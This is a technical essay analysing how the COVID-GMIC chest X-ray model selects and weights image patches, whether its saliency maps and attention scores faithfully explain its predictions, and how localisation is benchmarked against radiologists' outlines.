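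The same happens between patients. If one patient's four maps are identical to another's but a twentieth as bright, both patients get patches in the same six places. Adding a constant to every cell of a map doesn't move the patches either. The patches show where a map is high relative to the rest of that map, so a clinician has to get the level of risk from the predicted probability.

Shamout and colleagues don't explain why they normalise the maps. A plausible reason is that the maps for later windows would otherwise dominate the sum, since about twice as many test exams preceded deterioration within 96 hours as within 24. Normalisation gives the map for each window the same range, but it does so even when a map contains almost no information.

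Suppose the 96-hour map from the example stays the same, but the 24-hour map is nearly flat, with 0.012 in the four cells at the top right (rows 1 and 2, columns 4 and 5) and 0.010 everywhere else. Such a difference could easily be noise. Normalisation turns the 0.012 into 1 and the 0.010 into 0, so the top-right corner scores 4. The bright block, where the 96-hour map has values of 0.80, ties with it for first place, also scoring 4, because the 24-hour map now adds nothing there. If the algorithm had added the raw maps instead, the block would have scored 3.24 and the corner 0.048.

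On the full-size grid, noise is more likely to affect the later picks than the first. Suppose one window's map is independent noise that normalisation has spread evenly between 0 and 1. It adds about 32 points to each square of 64 cells, with a standard deviation of about 2.3. A variation of a few points can't displace a square that is bright in the other three windows and may score over 100. By the fifth or sixth pick, though, the remaining squares may differ by only a few points, so the noise could change their order. Noise in real maps would have a larger effect, because neighbouring cells tend to have similar values and their errors don't cancel out.

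One extreme cell can have the opposite effect. If a map runs from 0.2 to 0.4 except for a single cell at 1.0, normalisation squeezes the other cells into the range from 0 to 0.25, so that window has little influence on where most of the patches go.

The sum also does not show which time window a patch came from. An area at the maximum of the 24-hour map and the minimum of the other three adds 1 per cell to T, as does an area at a quarter of the range in all four. Only the individual maps, which Shamout and colleagues print next to the patches, show which window made an area stand out.

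### How far patches can overlap

According to *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*, the zeroing step ensures that patches "do not significantly overlap". But the patches in the worked example overlap by one cell in four, and the overlap can be much larger on the full-size grid.

If a 9 by 9 square of cells is uniformly bright and the rest of the map is zero, the first patch covers 8 by 8 of those cells, say the ones at the upper left. That leaves an L-shaped strip of 17 cells, one cell wide, along the right and bottom edges. The patch that covers the most of this strip is the first one shifted one cell down and one cell to the right. It adds 15 new cells, but the other 49, more than three quarters of the patch, are already in the first. The two remaining cells are at opposite corners, too far apart for one patch to hold both, so the third and fourth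 patches each cover one. Four of the six patches are then spent on a single bright area 288 pixels wide. In a real map, the third patch would probably cover faint values elsewhere instead, but the second could well overlap the first this much.

Large overlaps arise mainly when a bright area is slightly bigger than a patch in both directions. If the area is too long in only one direction, the algorithm loses nothing by moving the second patch along until it clears the first, unless the edge of the image is in the way. The gain from overlap is also limited. With one earlier patch and enough room around it, the new cells in an overlapping patch form a strip beside the first patch and a strip above or below it. Sliding the patch sideways until it clears the first keeps all of the side strip, and sliding it up or down keeps all of the other strip. The better move keeps at least half the gain,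 and in the worked example it keeps 1.75 out of 2.75.

Six patches may therefore show fewer than six separate places. A clinician who sees the same opacity in three of them might mistake it for three pieces of evidence, when the model has found a single opacity that doesn't fit within one patch.

### Order of selection and attention scores

The six patches have two rankings that are easy to confuse. One is the order in which the algorithm chose them, which depends only on the coarse maps. The scores used for this ranking never rise from one pick to the next, because zeroing never adds anything to T. In the worked example, they fall from 8 to 2.75.

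The other ranking comes from the attention scores, which the model calculates only after the local network has examined the patches in detail. The order of selection has no effect at this stage, so shuffling the six patches would not change their attention scores or the prediction.

The rankings often differ because they use different information. The fourth pick has the highest sum only among the remaining cells, so it can be in an area that looks dark on the maps. This may explain why one patient's fourth patch had the highest attention score. A clinician who looked only at the first two or three picks would have missed the consolidation in that patch.

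Overlap also affects the attention scores. Suppose one of six patches contains an opacity and has a raw score of 2, while the other five have raw scores of 0. The attention score of the first patch is e² / (e² + 5), or about 0.60. Now suppose another of the six overlaps the first and contains the same opacity, so its raw score is also 2. Each of the two now has an attention score of about 0.39 and seems less important than the first patch did before, although the opacity's share of the total has risen from 0.60 to 0.79. It therefore makes more sense to compare attention scores between places on the X-ray than between individual patches.

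*An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* reports testing one to ten patches per mammogram image. Accuracy improved up to three patches and then levelled off.

### What the greedy rule guarantees

Greedy selection can miss the best set of patches. For example, if a row of four cells has the values 2, 3, 3 and 2, and each patch covers two neighbouring cells, the greedy rule first takes the middle pair, worth 6. Each remaining position then adds only 2, so two patches cover a total of 8, whereas the left and right pairs together would cover all 10.

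A standard argument about covering problems gives a limit on how badly the rule can do. The argument applies because the zeroing makes a square's score at any step exactly the saliency it would add to what the earlier patches already cover.

Let B be the most saliency that any six squares could cover together, counting each cell once, and let C be what the algorithm has covered so far. The six squares of the best set contain B in total, so at least B − C of their content is still uncovered. Since there are six of them, at least one would add (B − C)/6 or more. The algorithm takes the square that adds the most, so it gains at least this much. Each pick therefore closes at least a sixth of the gap to B and leaves at most five sixths of it. After six picks the gap is at most

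(5/6)⁶ · B ≈ 0.335 · B

and the six patches cover at least 66.5% of the best possible total. In the row of four cells, where there are two picks, the same argument guarantees 1 − (1/2)², or 75%, and the algorithm reached 80%.

The guarantee would be weaker if patches could not overlap. A square can overlap at most four squares of its own size that don't overlap one another, so each pick blocks at most four patches from the best non-overlapping set. Each of those four was still available when the algorithm made the pick, so none is worth more than the pick. The total is therefore at least a quarter of what the best non-overlapping set covers. In the row of four cells, the first pick would be the middle pair, leaving no room for a second patch and a total of 6 out of 10.

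The same thing can happen on the full grid. Four patches that start in rows 8 and 23 and in columns 8 and 23 leave gaps of at most seven cells between and around them, so a fifth patch, eight cells across, doesn't fit. A developer who wanted six separate patches would need a better search or would have to accept fewer than six. Allowing some overlap, as the NYU group did, is a reasonable way to avoid the problem.

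The six patches always cover at least 32% of the total saliency in T. The 32-by-32 grid divides into exactly 16 patch-sized squares, so at every step at least one of them contains at least a sixteenth of the remaining saliency, and the best of the 625 positions contains at least as much. Six picks therefore leave at most (15/16)⁶, or about 68%, of the total. On a map with one or two compact bright areas, the patches would cover nearly all the saliency, but on a diffuse map more than half of it can lie outside them.

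These steps don't ensure that any patch contains the brightest point of the map. If a single cell has the maximum value of 4 and is surrounded by zeros, its square scores 4. Any other square scores higher if its 64 cells average more than 0.0625, which is under 2% of the maximum. If six separate squares score higher, none of the six patches contains the brightest cell.

All of these guarantees concern how efficiently the algorithm collects saliency from the summed map T. If one of the four maps consists of stretched noise, the algorithm collects that noise just as efficiently. The guarantees do not imply that the patches contain disease or that the prediction depends on them.

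### How often patches would hit disease by chance

Six patches that don't overlap cover 37.5% of a chest X-ray (6 × 64 = 384 of the 1,024 cells), or 29% if each patch is 224 pixels wide. On the much larger mammograms for which the NYU group designed the method, six 256-pixel patches cover only 7%.

So when a patch overlaps an opacity, this might be a coincidence. To get a feeling for the numbers, divide the X-ray into its 16 patch-sized squares and choose six of them at random. The chance that at least one of the six contains disease depends on how many of the 16 squares are diseased:

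| Diseased squares out of 16 | Chance that six random patches include at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 37.5% |
| 2 | 62.5% |
| 3 | 78.6% |
| 4 | 88.5% |

COVID-19 pneumonia usually affects both lungs, so the lower rows of the table apply. Even these figures are too low as a baseline, because a model that had learned only to find the lungs would exceed them. If the lungs filled ten of the 16 squares and all six patches fell within them, the patches would hit a single diseased square 60% of the time. A test of whether the patches find disease should therefore compare them with random patches placed inside the lungs.

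There is evidence that the same algorithm does far better than chance on mammograms. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Weakly-supervised High-resolution Segmentation of Mammography Images for Breast Cancer Diagnosis*, used it in GLAM, a model that draws detailed outlines of lesions. They tested it on images in which radiologists had marked a lesion. At least one of the first three patches contained a lesion in 260 of 300 images with benign lesions (87%) and in 69 of 75 images with malignant ones (92%). GLAM's patches are 512 pixels wide, so three of them cover about 14% of a mammogram. Random placement could not plausibly come close to these results, even allowing for the dark background around the breast.

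GLAM also shows failures among the remaining cases. In one, the lesion is larger than the patch, so the model outlines only part of it. In another, the patches miss the lesion and the detailed map is useless. Liu and colleagues therefore average the detailed map with the coarse one to limit the effect of badly chosen patches. They also found that the best number of patches differs between training and use. During training, six worked better than one or three, partly because a larger set is more likely to include the lesion. When the trained model outlined lesions in new images, a single patch gave better results for most of them because extra patches add false alarms, but it failed completely for some.

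Shamout and colleagues report no such count for COVID-GMIC. As evidence that the patches fall on relevant areas, they offer only four printed examples, all from patients with widespread opacities who needed intensive care and intubation within 48 hours. With disease that extensive, even random patches would often land on some of it.

### Other ways to extract regions

Another common method, instead of greedy selection, is to cut out whatever exceeds a threshold on the map. *Diagnose like a Radiologist* (Guan, Huang and colleagues, 2018) does this for the 14 findings of ChestX-ray14. Its model, AG-CNN, first processes the whole X-ray. For each cell of the last feature grid, it takes the largest absolute value among 2,048 features. It keeps the cells above a threshold of 0.7, draws a rectangle around the largest connected area, enlarges that part of the X-ray to full size, and passes it to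 a second network. A final layer combines the features from both networks.

The rectangle adapts to the size of the highlighted area, so an area slightly too big for a standard patch doesn't produce two nearly identical patches. But there is only one rectangle, so if both lungs contain opacities, one may fall outside it. The map is also less specific than COVID-GMIC's because it doesn't use the weights that connect features to findings. A cell can therefore be bright because of a feature that has no bearing on the diagnosis. *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images* describes AG-CNN as selecting one patch for each class, but the formula doesn't depend on class and gives one patch per image.

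These are the AUCs with a ResNet-50 as the underlying network:

| Finding | Whole image only | Cropped region only | Both combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 findings | 0.841 | 0.817 | 0.868 |
| Nodule | 0.780 | 0.736 | 0.827 |
| Pneumonia | 0.783 | 0.716 | 0.776 |

Cropping helped most with nodules, which are small. For pneumonia, the combined model did slightly worse than the model that used only the whole image. Guan and colleagues suggest that pneumonia covers a large area and produces a scattered heatmap, so a high threshold leaves only a tiny crop. COVID-GMIC may have the same problem, because its task is much closer to detecting pneumonia than to detecting nodules, although its six patches lose less than a single crop does.

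In another experiment in the same paper, the researchers gave the whole image to both networks. The combined AUC was 0.851, so about 0.017 of the gain came from the crop and the rest from having a second network. They also tried replacing the largest absolute value in each cell with two kinds of average. The combined AUC stayed between 0.867 and 0.868, so a good AUC is weak evidence for which of several possible maps is the right one.

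Raising the threshold shrinks the crop and removes information. At 0.1, the crop is nearly the whole image, and the second network alone reaches 0.828, close to the first network's 0.841. The combined model is less sensitive to the threshold and does best between 0.6 and 0.8, since the whole image makes up for a poor crop. COVID-GMIC doesn't use a threshold to select patches, but its fixed patch size similarly limits how much of the image each patch includes.

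In *Deep Learning COVID-19 Features on CXR using Limited Training Data Sets*, Oh, Park and Ye (2020) chose patches before making any map. They had only 354 training images, so they cut many patches from each to give the classifier more to learn from. One network outlines the lungs and blacks out everything else. The software then cuts 100 patches of 224 pixels, centred on random points inside the lungs, and a second network classifies each as normal, bacterial pneumonia, tuberculosis or viral pneumonia, which includes COVID-19. The most frequent class becomes the diagnosis.

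This design uses no map at that stage, so a poor map can't direct the network to the wrong place. A marker in the corner of the film can't influence the diagnosis either, as long as the lung outline is correct. The vote is a weakness, because an opacity that appears in only 20 of the 100 patches could be outvoted by the 80 that look normal, whereas COVID-GMIC could use its attention scores to give most of the weight to one abnormal patch.

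The software makes the heatmap last. For each patch, it makes a Grad-CAM map, rescales it to run from 0 to 1, and multiplies it by the probability that the patch shows the disease in question. Each point of the final map is the average over all patches that contain it. If two patches cover a point, with rescaled values of 0.8 and 1.0 and disease probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the point gets (0.72 + 0.20)/2 = 0.46. Without the probabilities it would get 0.90, and more than half of that would come from a patch to which the network gives a low disease probability. Multiplying by the probability restores the information that rescaling removes. COVID-GMIC could do something similar by multiplying each normalised map by the predicted risk for its window before adding the maps. The meaningless corner would then no longer tie with the bright block in the example with the nearly flat 24-hour map.

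A more recent design uses anatomy to define the regions. In *Region-specific Risk Quantification for Interpretable Prognosis of COVID-19*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2024) predict the risk of death from a chest X-ray. They make a Grad-CAM map for the risk score, and a separate detector draws boxes around 29 anatomical regions. If the detector misses a region, a small network estimates its position from the other boxes. They add up the map's values inside each box, normalise the sums, multiply them by the patient's overall risk score, and list the regions from highest to lowest.

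A clinician gets a list of named regions, which is easier to compare between patients than a set of squares. The multiplication gives a low-risk patient low scores everywhere but cannot change the order of regions for a given patient. Zhong and colleagues do not say whether they divide each sum by the area of its box. If they don't, a box around a whole lung will outrank a smaller box inside it, even when all the highlighted cells are in the smaller one. The model ranks patients fairly well, with 76% of comparable pairs in the right order at the hospital that supplied its training data and 73% at another, but the only evidence for the regional scores is one printed case.

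In COVID-GMIC and AG-CNN, the model's first impression of the X-ray determines which parts it examines closely, so an error at the start can carry over into the second look. *Anatomy-XNet* (2021) avoids this by guiding the network's attention with an outline of the anatomy instead of the model's own prediction. In the system of Zhong and colleagues, the problem does not arise, because the prediction is complete before the software draws any boxes. For the same reason, a misplaced box would mislead the reader without changing the prediction. The designs compare as follows:

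| Design | What determines the regions | Regions per X-ray or mammogram | Do the regions feed into the prediction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-GMIC | Highest remaining sum over four normalised maps | Six squares of 256 pixels | Yes, together with the whole image |
| GLAM | The same rule with two maps | Six squares of 512 pixels in training, one in use | No, they refine the outline of the lesion |
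| AG-CNN | A threshold on one map | One rectangle of variable size | Yes, together with the whole image |
| Random lung patches | Chance, within the outline of the lungs | 100 squares of 224 pixels | Yes, they are the only input |
| Anatomical boxes | A separate detector | 29 named boxes | No |

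## Does the model depend on the patches it selects?

Shamout and colleagues prefer COVID-GMIC's built-in maps to Grad-CAM maps of an ordinary network. They warn that gradient-based maps can mislead and can shift with minor changes to the image, and they call their architecture "inherently interpretable". The argument for this is that COVID-GMIC uses its patches as inputs, so different patches can change its prediction, whereas a Grad-CAM map is computed after the prediction and doesn't affect it.

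The local network receives only the pixels inside the six patches, so for a given set of patches, nothing elsewhere on the X-ray can alter the local prediction Lₜ. This is an advantage over Grad-CAM, which does not guarantee that a prediction depends only on the regions it highlights. But the risk that the developers report is a different number from Lₜ, and the model takes several more steps to get from the patches to that risk.

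### From the map to the reported risk

The global prediction Gₜ is the average of the highest cells in the map for window t, so it can be computed exactly from the map. But the map doesn't identify which pixels made a cell bright. Counting back through the layers of a standard ResNet-18 shows that each cell can draw on a square 435 pixels wide, although it lines up with a square only 32 pixels wide. A cell over the lung could therefore be bright because of something about 200 pixels away.

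The final prediction Fₜ depends much less directly on the map than the global prediction Gₜ does. Halving every value in all four maps, with the rest of the network unchanged, would halve Gₜ, say from 0.72 to 0.36. Fₜ wouldn't change, because normalisation would keep the patches in the same places and the whole-image features would stay the same. In practice Gₜ and Fₜ will often agree, since training fits both to the same labels and both use the same feature grid, but they can disagree for a particular patient.

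How much of Fₜ comes from the patches is a matter of simple arithmetic, because the last layer is linear. For one time window, let c₁ be the layer's weights on the whole-image maxima m, and c₂ its weights on the patch summary q. Since q is the attention-weighted average of the patch vectors hⱼ, the score before the sigmoid is, apart from a constant,

score = c₁ · m + Σⱼ αⱼ (c₂ · hⱼ)

If the whole-image part of the score is 1.2, the patch part is 0.2 and the constant is zero, the predicted risk is 0.80, compared with 0.77 without the patch part. A clinician who studied all six patches would therefore see the source of only a small fraction of the score.

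One patient's split can be misleading, because a whole-image part that is 1.2 for every patient doesn't affect how patients rank. Measuring how much each part varies between patients would be more informative. Shamout and colleagues don't report this, but the developers released their code and trained weights, so anyone with suitable X-rays could measure it.

Averaging further weakens the link between the selected patches and the reported risk. The reported risk combines predictions from nine networks, each applied to ten altered versions of the X-ray, including mirror images and rotations of up to 45 degrees. If one network predicts a risk of 0.90 and the other eight predict 0.50, the average is 0.54. Showing the first network's patches next to that average would pair it with patches from a much higher prediction. The full system then adds the clinical model's prediction, which has between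 19% and 38% of the weight, depending on the time window.

| Number | What goes into it |
|---|---|
| Global prediction | The highest cells of one saliency map |
| Local prediction | The six patches |
| Final prediction | The six patches, plus the strongest response of each feature anywhere in the image |
| Reported image risk | Final predictions from nine networks and ten versions of the X-ray |
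| Combined risk | The reported image risk, plus vital signs, laboratory results and other clinical data |

If the developers had reported Lₜ as the prediction, the image could have affected the prediction only through the patches. In mammography, this would have lowered GMIC's average AUC for malignant findings from 0.913 to 0.897. Whether the lower AUC is acceptable depends on how much a hospital values knowing which pixels the model used.

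In *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks*, Arya, Agnihotri and colleagues (2025) tested B-cos networks, a design in which the map accounts for the whole output. These networks replace the usual layers with ones that measure how well the features align with the learned weights. For any image, such a network reduces to a weighted sum of the input, and the terms of that sum form the map. On chest X-rays the standard version predicted about as well as ordinary networks, but its maps had severe grid-like artefacts that made them unsuitable for clinical use. Arya and colleagues removed the artefacts by changing how the network shrinks its feature grids. Smoothing the maps would have been easier, but they would then no longer have matched the calculation.

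### What the mammography experiments measure

Shamout and colleagues report no experiment that changes how COVID-GMIC chooses or weights its patches. The closest evidence comes from mammography, in *An interpretable classifier for high-resolution breast cancer screening images*. The NYU group trained one version of GMIC on randomly placed patches, and another that gave all six patches equal attention. These are the average AUCs of the local prediction:

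| Patches | Attention | Malignant findings | Benign findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected from the maps | Learned | 0.898 | 0.780 |
| Selected from the maps | Equal | 0.874 | 0.776 |
| Random | Learned | 0.629 | 0.658 |

The local network depends on which patches are selected, because with random patches it ranks malignant cases only a little better than chance. Learned attention matters much less, and for benign findings it makes almost no difference.

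The gap between selected and random patches would probably be smaller on chest X-rays, where six patches cover much more of the image and the disease is often widespread. The experiment also measured only the local prediction. A final prediction with random patches could still use the whole-image features, which seem to help a good deal. When the NYU group added patches, the local prediction improved more than the final one, which the researchers attribute to the whole-image features.

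They also compared the outputs of their five best GMIC networks:

| Output | Malignant findings | Benign findings |
|---|---|---|
| Global prediction | 0.892 | 0.776 |
| Local prediction | 0.897 | 0.778 |
| Average of the two | 0.905 | 0.785 |
| Final prediction | 0.913 | 0.791 |

Some of the improvement from 0.892 to 0.913 could come from whole-image features rather than the patches. Besides the patch summary, the final layer receives the maximum of every whole-image feature, which the global prediction doesn't use. To separate the two effects, the researchers would have needed a classifier that uses the maxima alone.

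The high AUC of the local prediction doesn't show whether the model depends on the patches either. A tumour may produce a strong signal in both the whole-image features and a patch. The final layer could then put nearly all its weight on the whole-image signal, and the local prediction would still reach 0.897 because it has its own output layer.

The versions with random patches and equal attention are also limited as evidence about faithfulness because they are separately trained networks. A network trained on random patches learns to predict from them, so its AUC indicates how much useful information they contain, and the comparison shows that selected patches contain more. It doesn't show what the original network used for any particular woman's mammogram, which would require keeping that network fixed and changing the image.

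Another experiment in the same article varied the pooling rule, which determines how many cells of the map count towards the global prediction. The researchers trained five networks for each setting and compared the maps with radiologists' outlines of lesions. They measured overlap with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. It ranges from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match.

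| Cells that count | AUC, malignant | Overlap with malignant lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Highest cell only | 0.890 | 0.127 |
| Top 1% | 0.906 | 0.190 |
| Top 3% | 0.913 | 0.228 |
| Top 10% | 0.914 | 0.156 |
| Top 20% | 0.907 | 0.126 |
| All cells | 0.903 | 0.065 |

Across all the settings, the AUC stays between 0.89 and 0.92, and the differences are about as large as those between networks trained in the same way. The overlap, however, varies more than threefold. So networks that rank patients about equally well can have very different maps, depending on a setting that the clinician never sees. The developers of COVID-GMIC chose their pooling setting by how well the model predicted deterioration, which this experiment suggests is a poor way to choose between maps.

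### How a choice of patch can give away the answer

Even a model that predicts from its selected regions alone can have a misleading explanation. In *Have We Learned to Explain?*, Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) studied systems in which a selector network receives the whole input and picks a few parts, and a predictor network receives only those parts. Developers often train the two together, rewarding accurate predictions from small selections.

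One such system, L2X, identified handwritten digits with 96.0% accuracy from a single pixel out of 784. No single pixel contains that much information about a digit. The selector had classified the digit from the whole image and encoded the answer in its choice of pixel, for example by picking one position for every 3 and another for every 7, and the predictor had learned to decode it. A user who looked at the chosen pixel to find out why the system answered "3" would learn nothing about the shape of the digit.

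Jethani and colleagues prove that the training rewards this. The best solution for a jointly trained selector and predictor selects at most one feature per input if the input fully determines the label, there are no more classes than input features, and training penalizes larger selections more.

To detect such codes, they built EVAL-X, a separate predictor trained on inputs with a random half of the features hidden. Because the hiding doesn't depend on the label, EVAL-X can't learn a code and has to use the visible values. Given the pixels L2X had chosen, it identified 11.4% of the digits, close to the 10% expected from guessing.

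The same thing happened on chest X-rays. The researchers took 5,600 NIH images, about half of them showing an enlarged heart, and trained selectors to pick small blocks of each image. A predictor using the whole image was 78.0% accurate. L2X reached 75.0% with ten blocks, which alone would suggest an excellent explanation, but EVAL-X reached only 54.0% on the same blocks, close to chance.

Their remedy, REAL-X, trains the predictor on random selections, as EVAL-X does, and then trains the selector to choose parts that help this predictor. A code in the selections is useless because the predictor has never had a chance to learn one. On the digits, REAL-X was right 93.8% of the time, slightly less often than L2X, but EVAL-X could identify 86.7% of the digits from REAL-X's selections. On the X-rays, the blocks it selected followed the edges of the heart, where a radiologist would measure it.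 Two radiologists ranked the selections of four methods on 50 X-rays by whether they gave enough information for the diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others averaged between 2.29 and 3.57.

In *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) define an explanation as encoding the answer if knowing which parts it selected helps to predict the label even when the values in those parts are already known. Their example uses three coin flips, a, b and c. The label matches a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and matches b with the same probability if c is 0. An explanation that highlights a when c is 1, and b when c is 0, seems sensible. If it highlights a, and a is 1, the label is 1 with probability 0.9. But someone who knew only that a is 1, and not why it was highlighted, would have to allow for both values of c, which gives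 a probability of 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.7. The difference comes from c, which determines what the explanation highlights but isn't shown.

This kind of encoding is subtler than L2X's single pixel because the highlighted value does matter. Puli and colleagues prove that EVAL-X can miss it. When an explanation may select only one input, EVAL-X scores the encoding explanation above one that always shows c. They developed another score, STRIPE-X, which accounts for the extra information in the selection and ranks every non-encoding explanation above every encoding one.

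COVID-GMIC has enough possible patch locations to encode its prediction in them. Its four nested labels allow only five outcomes (deterioration within 24, 48, 72 or 96 hours, or none), while each patch can go in 625 places. The local network doesn't receive a patch's coordinates, but it can often infer them from the patch's contents, since a shoulder looks different from the base of a lung.

Its training encourages such a code much less than L2X's did. The weights that turn features into maps get no training signal from the patch predictions, so training doesn't reward them for producing a useful code. Normalisation also removes the overall brightness of the maps before the patches are chosen, so only the pattern of a map could carry a code.

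A code could still arise by accident, because the local network learns from whatever patches it gets. Suppose the maps of low-risk patients happen to peak near the shoulders, and those of high-risk patients at the lung bases. The local network could then learn to associate any patch from a lung base with high risk, whether or not it contains an opacity. A clinician who saw a lung patch with a high attention score would assume that something in it had raised the predicted risk.

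In mammography, the local AUC could fall from 0.898 to 0.629 because random patches miss the lesion, or because they no longer carry coded information from the global network. Missed lesions are the more likely cause, given how often the same selection rule found lesions in GLAM. Nobody has published a comparable count for COVID-GMIC. One could check for a code there by training a local network on random patches from inside the lungs and then testing it on the selected ones. If it predicted deterioration about as well as the original local network, the contents of the patches would be enough to explain the result. Oh and colleagues trained their COVID-19 classifier on random lung patches, so it can't have learned such a code.

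### Attention scores as explanations

COVID-GMIC displays an attention score next to each patch, which Shamout and colleagues describe as indicating the patch's relevance to the prediction. This can mislead because each patch contributes αⱼ (c₂ · hⱼ) to the final score, where αⱼ is the attention score and c₂ · hⱼ is a separate score for the patch that can be negative.

In the earlier example, the patch part of the score was 0.2. It might have arisen like this:

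| Patch | Attention | Own score | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | −0.4 | −0.2 |
| B | 0.20 | 2.0 | 0.4 |
| The other four together | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

Patch A has by far the highest attention, but it lowers the predicted risk. The patches raise the risk overall only because of patch B. The display would show 0.50 next to A and 0.20 next to B, so a clinician would probably think A was the main reason for the raised risk. Each time window also has its own weights c₂, so the same patch, with the same attention score, could raise the 24-hour risk and lower the 96-hour risk.

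*Rethinking Attention-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Pathological Image Classification* (2024) makes this point about microscope slides, for models with the same gated attention. It proposes a score that combines a patch's attention with the patch's own prediction, and the sign of the score shows whether the patch counts for or against the diagnosis. The score uses attention values from before they are scaled to add up to one, so that users can compare patches from different slides. COVID-GMIC could display something similar without retraining, because it already computes the values this requires.

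*CAR-MIL* (2026) tested attention more directly, using synthetic data in which the researchers knew which items contained the evidence. If attention measured importance, removing the items with the highest scores should steadily lower the model's confidence. In a standard attention model, confidence moved up and down instead. The paper's method, which trains attention with counterfactual comparisons, produced a smooth decline in confidence but reduced predictive performance.

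In the NYU group's experiment, a network that gave all six patches equal attention had an AUC only 0.024 lower for malignant findings and 0.004 lower for benign ones than the network with learned attention. Learned attention helps somewhat, but a model can do nearly as well without it, so attention scores are weak evidence about which patch a prediction needed.

### Direct evidence from GMIC and COVID-GMIC

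In *Differences between human and machine perception in medical diagnosis*, Makino, Jastrzębski and colleagues (2020) tested five trained GMIC networks, without retraining them, on blurred mammograms. Seven radiologists marked up to three of the most suspicious regions on each image in 120 exams. The researchers then blurred the images inside those regions, outside them or everywhere, and measured how well the networks still separated malignant cases from the rest.

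For microcalcifications (tiny specks of calcium), mildly blurring only the regions that radiologists had marked as suspicious harmed the predictions about as much as mildly blurring the whole image. At those levels, the networks relied mainly on the marked regions. With stronger blurring, the harm from blurring inside the regions levelled off, while blurring outside them kept making the predictions worse.

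For soft tissue lesions such as masses, blurring outside the marked regions harmed the networks' performance about as much as blurring the whole image, and blurring inside them did less harm. Makino and colleagues conclude that the fine detail the networks use may be scattered across the image. Blurring whole images of these lesions barely affected the radiologists' performance, so this detail wasn't necessary for the diagnosis.

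The result doesn't show that GMIC relies on areas outside its own patches, because radiologists drew the regions and the six patches may include some of the scattered detail. Blurring also creates images unlike those in the training data. When the researchers trained new networks on blurred mammograms, those networks separated soft tissue lesions about as well as the originals did on sharp ones, so much of the original drop may come from unfamiliar images rather than lost information. The 720 exams in the wider study also included only 30 malignant soft tissue lesions. Still, blurring only the places that looked unremarkable to radiologists made GMIC's predictions worse, which its built-in patches might seem to rule out.

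The published evidence that COVID-GMIC's patches matter consists of the four printed cases. Shamout and colleagues observe that the maps highlight opacities and consolidation, which other studies have linked to deterioration. All four patients deteriorated, so a reader can't tell whether the model picks out the same places in patients who did not deteriorate.

The most useful case is the one in which the maps missed a consolidation, a dense area of disease. In their preprint, Shamout and colleagues suggest that this happened because the model emphasises only the most informative regions. Their explanation relies on the unproven assumption that a region is uninformative to the model if the map leaves it dark.

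## Do the highlighted regions match what radiologists mark?

Four printed cases are too few to show how often a model's maps highlight visible disease. For models that diagnose rather than forecast, researchers can measure this by asking radiologists to outline a finding on hundreds of X-rays and comparing the outlines with the highlighted areas. This comparison measures localisation, and it helps assess faithfulness only when combined with other evidence about what the model uses.

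### Overlap and hit rate

Intersection over union (IoU) is the area two regions share divided by the total area they cover together. It runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. *RadSight* (2026) presents a model that draws boxes around findings and gives an example of a pneumothorax (air between the lung and the chest wall). The reference box runs from 58% to 75% of the image along one side and from 22% to 34% along the other, so it covers 0.17 × 0.12 = 0.0204 of the image. RadSight's box covers 0.0247 of the image and contains the whole reference box, so its IoU is 0.0204/0.0247, or 0.83. The box from another model, Hulu-Med, also contains the whole reference box but covers 0.32 of the image, so its IoU is 0.06.

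A saliency map has no sharp edge, so researchers have to choose a threshold and keep only the area above it. The threshold can change the IoU a good deal, because an area six times as large as the target can't have an IoU above one sixth. In *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, Qiu (2026) drew boxes around the brightest part of class activation maps. With the threshold at half of each map's range, the typical box was 5.9 times as large as the radiologist's, and 53% of boxes reached an IoU of 0.1. Raising the threshold to 70% of the range shrank the typical box to 2.1 times the radiologist's and increased the share of boxes that reached an IoU of 0.1 to 59%.

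Hit rate can be calculated without a threshold. It is the share of X-rays on which the brightest point of the map lies inside the radiologist's outline, so the rest of the map doesn't affect it.

The same image can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021) show a map for fluid around the lung that has an IoU of only 0.078 but counts as a hit. On another X-ray, two outlines of an enlarged mediastinum (the space between the lungs) overlap well (IoU 0.682), but the point chosen as most representative lies outside the reference outline.

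### The CheXlocalize benchmark

Most later studies use CheXlocalize, a benchmark that Saporta and colleagues created from X-rays taken at Stanford Hospital. The test set has 668 images from 500 patients and covers ten findings, including an enlarged heart, consolidation, pleural effusion, lung lesions and support devices such as tubes and pacemakers. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines. Three others outlined the same findings and marked the most representative point of each, and their agreement with the reference outlines is the human benchmark.

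The researchers tested seven saliency methods: Grad-CAM, its variant Grad-CAM++, integrated gradients, Eigen-CAM, DeepLIFT, layer-wise relevance propagation and occlusion. They tested the first three on three architectures (DenseNet-121, ResNet-152 and Inception-v4) and the other four only on DenseNet-121. For each combination, they trained an ensemble of 30 networks. They compared maps and radiologists only on X-rays where the ensemble had correctly detected the finding, so that a missed diagnosis would not be treated as a failure of the map.

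Grad-CAM on DenseNet-121 generally did best, but it did worse than the radiologists. According to the July 2022 version of the preprint, its IoU was on average 26.6% lower than theirs (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). It did worst on lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower and its hit rate 65.9% lower.

For support devices, localisation lagged far behind classification. The ensemble detected them with an AUC of 0.969, but the maps had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357. One likely cause is that Grad-CAM's grid had only 14 by 14 cells. On an X-ray about 2,000 pixels wide, each cell is about 140 pixels wide, too coarse to follow a thin tube. More generally, the maps overlapped less with findings that were small, elongated or irregular. The network may also have detected some devices indirectly. For example, patients with tubes are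 often too ill to stand, and the network may have picked up on how X-rays taken in bed look different. The benchmark can't separate these two explanations.

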